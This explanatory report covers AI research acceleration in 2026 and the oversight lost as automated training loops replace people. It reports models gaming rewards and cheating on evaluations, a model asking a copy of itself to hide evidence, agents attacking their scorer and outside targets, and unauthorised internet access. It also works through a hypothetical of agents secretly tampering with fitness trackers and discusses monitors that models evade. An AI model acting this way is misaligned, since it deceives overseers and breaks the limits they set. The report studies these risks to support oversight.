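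His most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI. In the first seven months of 2026, its models completed without help 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80 percent of those that would take about 15 minutes. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview completed 80 percent of tasks that would take a person about three hours. Real research therefore seems much harder for models than benchmark tasks of the same length, though the two results come from different models and different kinds of task.

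This is a good argument against the idea that AI was about to run a laboratory alone, but a weaker one against acceleration, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still make its users much faster. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of progress speeding up, which was a fair reading of the public data at the time.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Newer evidence points the other way. Before November 2026, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the rate of progress in its assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later about 1.7 times.

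On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent 11 weeks interviewing researchers and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

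The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. Benchmarks also measure well-specified tasks better than judgement. Overall, METR thinks progress on such tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

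METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of it, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. People still directed the research, and most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress from getting faster.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, acknowledged this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR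 took no payment from Anthropic, so its conclusions are better evidence than a company's own announcement, even with the redactions.

Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, now expect faster progress because of the report, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Their forecasts shouldn't count as separate confirmation, since they are reacting to the same assessment. Others expect the gains to fade. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI went very quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving major problems in mathematics, and that AI research similarly rewards persistence and a search for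 many small gains. But this comparison leaves out the compute bottleneck, because testing a mathematical proof doesn't require a cluster of chips.

One would also expect a doubling in speed if AI had only partly removed a bottleneck. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Amdahl's law, speeding up 55 percent of the work twelvefold would double the overall pace, even without feedback. To show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, METR would have to find that the pace keeps rising when human labour and compute do not increase.

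Inputs have recently changed too much for that test. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again once it passes 1 percent. Part of the recent gain may therefore come from a one-time shift of compute to these agents.

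## What oversight is lost when people leave the loop?

People who write tasks and read results in the improvement loop also notice when something has gone wrong, decide what counts as a good outcome, and limit how fast the work moves. A developer that automates their labour loses these functions unless it deliberately replaces them.

### Noticing bad tasks and false successes

Bailey's team found the flaws in its model's invented theorems by reading them. An automated checker would need a standard from outside the training loop to do the same, because a checker that learned from the same data as the solver may share its mistakes. When the checker fails, the training score usually keeps rising while scores on independent tests stay flat, as they nearly did in the third round of A-Evolve-Training. If the independent tests have the same flaw as the checker, the failure may not be visible.

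Human checking doesn't always have to grow with training. If a fraction f of the tasks are faulty, a person who reads n of them at random finds at least one faulty task with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Someone who reads 300 tasks has a 95 percent chance of encountering a fault that affects 1 percent of all tasks, whether there are a million tasks or ten billion. For a fault that affects one task in a million, they would have to read about three million tasks to have the same chance, and they would still have to recognise the fault. So a fixed number of people can protect against common, obvious faults, but not against rare ones that do serious harm.

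OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines combine human and automated checks. According to a Chinese report, 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, agents find and repair flawed environments, people also review the data, and developers look for signs that a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

### When a false success goes unnoticed

When a flawed coding test rewards a model for a false success, the damage may spread beyond the model's code. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to exploit flawed rewards in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports some of the same effect outside a company's production training. Both studies concern models that had learned to cheat, so they don't show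 how often ordinary training produces such models.

Cheating also makes a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

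| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It relied on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. An automated research loop would face the same problem whenever it chose between models. If its scorer missed all the cheating, this model's measured time horizon would be more than 20 times as long as if the scorer caught it.

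METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, some of which was fairly obvious. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to hide it. Suppose a monitor catches and reports 100 of 200 incidents. If it reports only 10 for the next model, there may have been 20 incidents, or 200 again if the new model evades the monitor 95 percent of the time. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

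In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating tried to manipulate the system that was scoring them and attacked targets unrelated to their assigned tasks, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked. The incident did little tangible damage, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. It shows that agents may attack a scorer instead of doing the task, though it isn't direct evidence of what training rewards teach, because it happened during an evaluation.

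OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that isolating highly capable models is not enough without other safeguards. The company now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools, and has its strongest models try to break out of its training systems. AI systems have therefore taken over part of the search for weaknesses. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, still found several new vulnerabilities in October.

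### Deciding what counts as a good outcome

Removing people from grading also removes a regular source of information about what they want. An automated replacement has to infer their preferences and keep up when those change. It has failed if measured outcomes improve while people are no better off.

Silver and Sutton sketch such a replacement in their essay on learning from experience. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this goal into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combined the measurements. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human feedback to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

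Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on this kind of agent, replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the proposal offers no solution to the problem of making agents want what people want. He argues that any such reward formula will give high rewards to some behaviour that nobody wants. User feedback can change the weight on each measurement, but that doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous. An agent could also earn more reward by pressuring or manipulating the user into giving good feedback.

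One of his examples, in which an agent attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, is a good test of both arguments. Suppose the reward is one point for every thousand steps the tracker records each day. With feedback, the agent also gets five times the user's satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the agent does | Recorded steps | User's satisfaction | Reward from steps alone | Reward with feedback | User's fitness |
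|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user to walk more | 9,000 | 6 | 9 | 39 | Improves |
| Attaches the tracker to a paint shaker | 30,000 | 0 | 30 | 30 | No change |
| Secretly makes the tracker overcount | 15,000 | 9 | 15 | 60 | No change |

If the reward depends on steps alone, the paint shaker earns the most. Adding user feedback corrects this because the user can see what happened to the tracker, which supports Silver and Sutton's argument. But secret tampering then earns the most, because the user is pleased with the false numbers. Adding heart rate to the reward might expose the tampering, unless the agent could alter that reading too. A fitness test that the agent couldn't influence would be more reliable, but a person would have to run it each time.

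The example supports Byrnes's main point, because feedback corrects only the failures that users can see. He also makes a much stronger claim, that unless someone invents new techniques, people could be almost certain that a powerful agent of this kind was only pretending to be kind.

Byrnes gives two reasons. First, developers currently observe what an agent does, change the reward, and try again. He expects this to stop working once agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide their intentions. Second, the values an agent learns can differ from its reward in unfamiliar situations, and it is too late to correct them if the agent has already escaped. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

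Byrnes doesn't apply this conclusion to today's language models. He thinks they behave fairly well mostly because pretraining makes them imitate people, and that an agent that learned only from experience wouldn't have these human habits. If he is right, models learn how to behave from human text, as well as facts, concepts and a language. Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to do without pretraining on human data, would then need another way to teach its agents good behavior. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but that nobody has found it. In an interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver also said that an enormous amount of research remains.

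But language models may be harder to correct than Byrnes expected. In the comments on his essay, he guessed that companies would soon fix their models' dishonesty without new ideas. More than a year later, METR found the highest rate of cheating by models it had seen. This weakens the case for relying on routine corrections, though it doesn't show that language models have the callous motives he fears in other agents.

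### Limiting the pace

People slow the loop down when they read results and approve the next step, and this delay gives evaluators and governments time to notice problems. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a laboratory produced a new model every month, the model covered by an assessment of that length would be at least two generations old by the time the assessment was finished.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that rapid automated progress could leave governments unaware of new threats, such as weapons or cyberattacks, until it was too late to respond, and that stolen models might continue to improve themselves. In a RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised a research agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build, because these agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data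 and models.

An automated brake would have to stop work whenever evidence of safety was missing, without waiting for evidence of harm. If it failed, models would be in use, or helping to train their successors, before anyone had finished assessing them.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, and argued that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

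### Five proposed checkpoints

| Checkpoint | Needed for it to work | Adopted by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a new model is used or helps to train another | Someone outside the company can check compliance | OpenAI's internal reviews; Anthropic's 14-day trial |
| A safety case before a large RL run | Tests that the model can't manipulate | OpenAI says it has introduced them |
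| Outside evaluators inside companies | Access, and freedom to publish | Work has begun at Anthropic |
| Reporting of how much research is automated | Common definitions | Some companies publish figures of their own |
| Agreed limits on pace | A measure of capability that competitors trust | No agreed limit; OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training |

**Approval and waiting periods.** In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a frontier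 model or using it internally, and the authorities could block either step. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, during which it may still use a model for safety and security research if it considers the model safe.

If each generation had to wait for the previous one, a 60-day rule would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day rule four, however fast AI systems worked. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. In the earlier growth example, a fixed delay turned runaway acceleration into steady exponential growth. But the rule would not limit how much each generation could improve, and older models could continue the research during the wait.

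Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's essay, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that it waited, and that the company decides which research counts as safety work. This is a serious weakness because some research, such as better methods for finding flawed environments, improves both safety and capabilities. Government inspection would help, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His view comes from Axios, as relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier* (2026). Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the essay appeared, so its motives deserve scrutiny, but they don't determine whether a waiting period would work.

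Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* acknowledges that the public mostly has to trust the laboratories, but opposes mandatory standards for now because policymakers may design them badly. Mowshowitz, by contrast, calls even the best practices that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches outside users. The company's policy was narrower in May, when its *Frontier Governance Framework* covered externally deployed models but only some risks from internal use.

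A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) supports requiring structured safety documents before any frontier RL run continues. Under its guidelines, a second staff member writes a report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. This last rule is a good replacement for human slowness because inattention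 stops the run instead of letting it continue.

The company doesn't claim that these documents can yet match the rigour of those used in aviation or nuclear power, since each increase in capability brings new complications. Some of the evidence comes from tests like METR's, which a model may manipulate. The people with vetoes work for the company that wants the training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether the plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it didn't claim to have reached the standard it was aiming for.

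Amodei also proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV Profit, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and would be free to publish with limited restrictions. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all endorsed the general idea of independent testing in July, but disagreed about Washington's role.

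An outside evaluator who can see everything but publish little may help the AI company more than the public. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's redactions limited METR's later assessment in a similar way.

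Outsiders can't tell how much human oversight remains without knowing how much research is automated. The figures that Sarma and colleagues found missing would be a good basis for a reporting rule. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies publish such information and that Congress require transparency about risks and incidents. It also recommends whistleblower protections, but these will help less as automation advances, because fewer employees will see the work closely enough to notice a problem.

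ABC News reports that Anthropic urged competitors to share figures like its R&D Automation Index. But the companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic measures work that Claude "leads" while OpenAI measures successful tasks and agent hours. McCandlish raised the risk of helping competitors go faster, which companies would largely avoid if they reported how much they had automated but not how they did it.

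**Limits on pace.** In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could change as safeguards improved.

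OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is especially serious for automated training, because a limit based on perplexity alone could miss gains from RL with automatic checks, the kind of progress that needs the fewest people. OpenAI also proposes using other evaluations, but leaves open who would enforce the limits.

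Some developers have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent gained unauthorised internet access, and resumed frontier RL on 1 October without live internet access. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no incident caused the delay, smaller experiments continued, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company's safeguards weren't ready.

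These decisions show that delays are possible, but each company set its own terms and could reverse its decision. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both companies have called for limits, but Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually becoming less involved in improving xAI's models. A company that slows down alone therefore risks falling behind one that doesn't.

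By December, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, and six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, the accord's first deadlines. The announced milestones don't include a waiting period before a new model can help train its successor.
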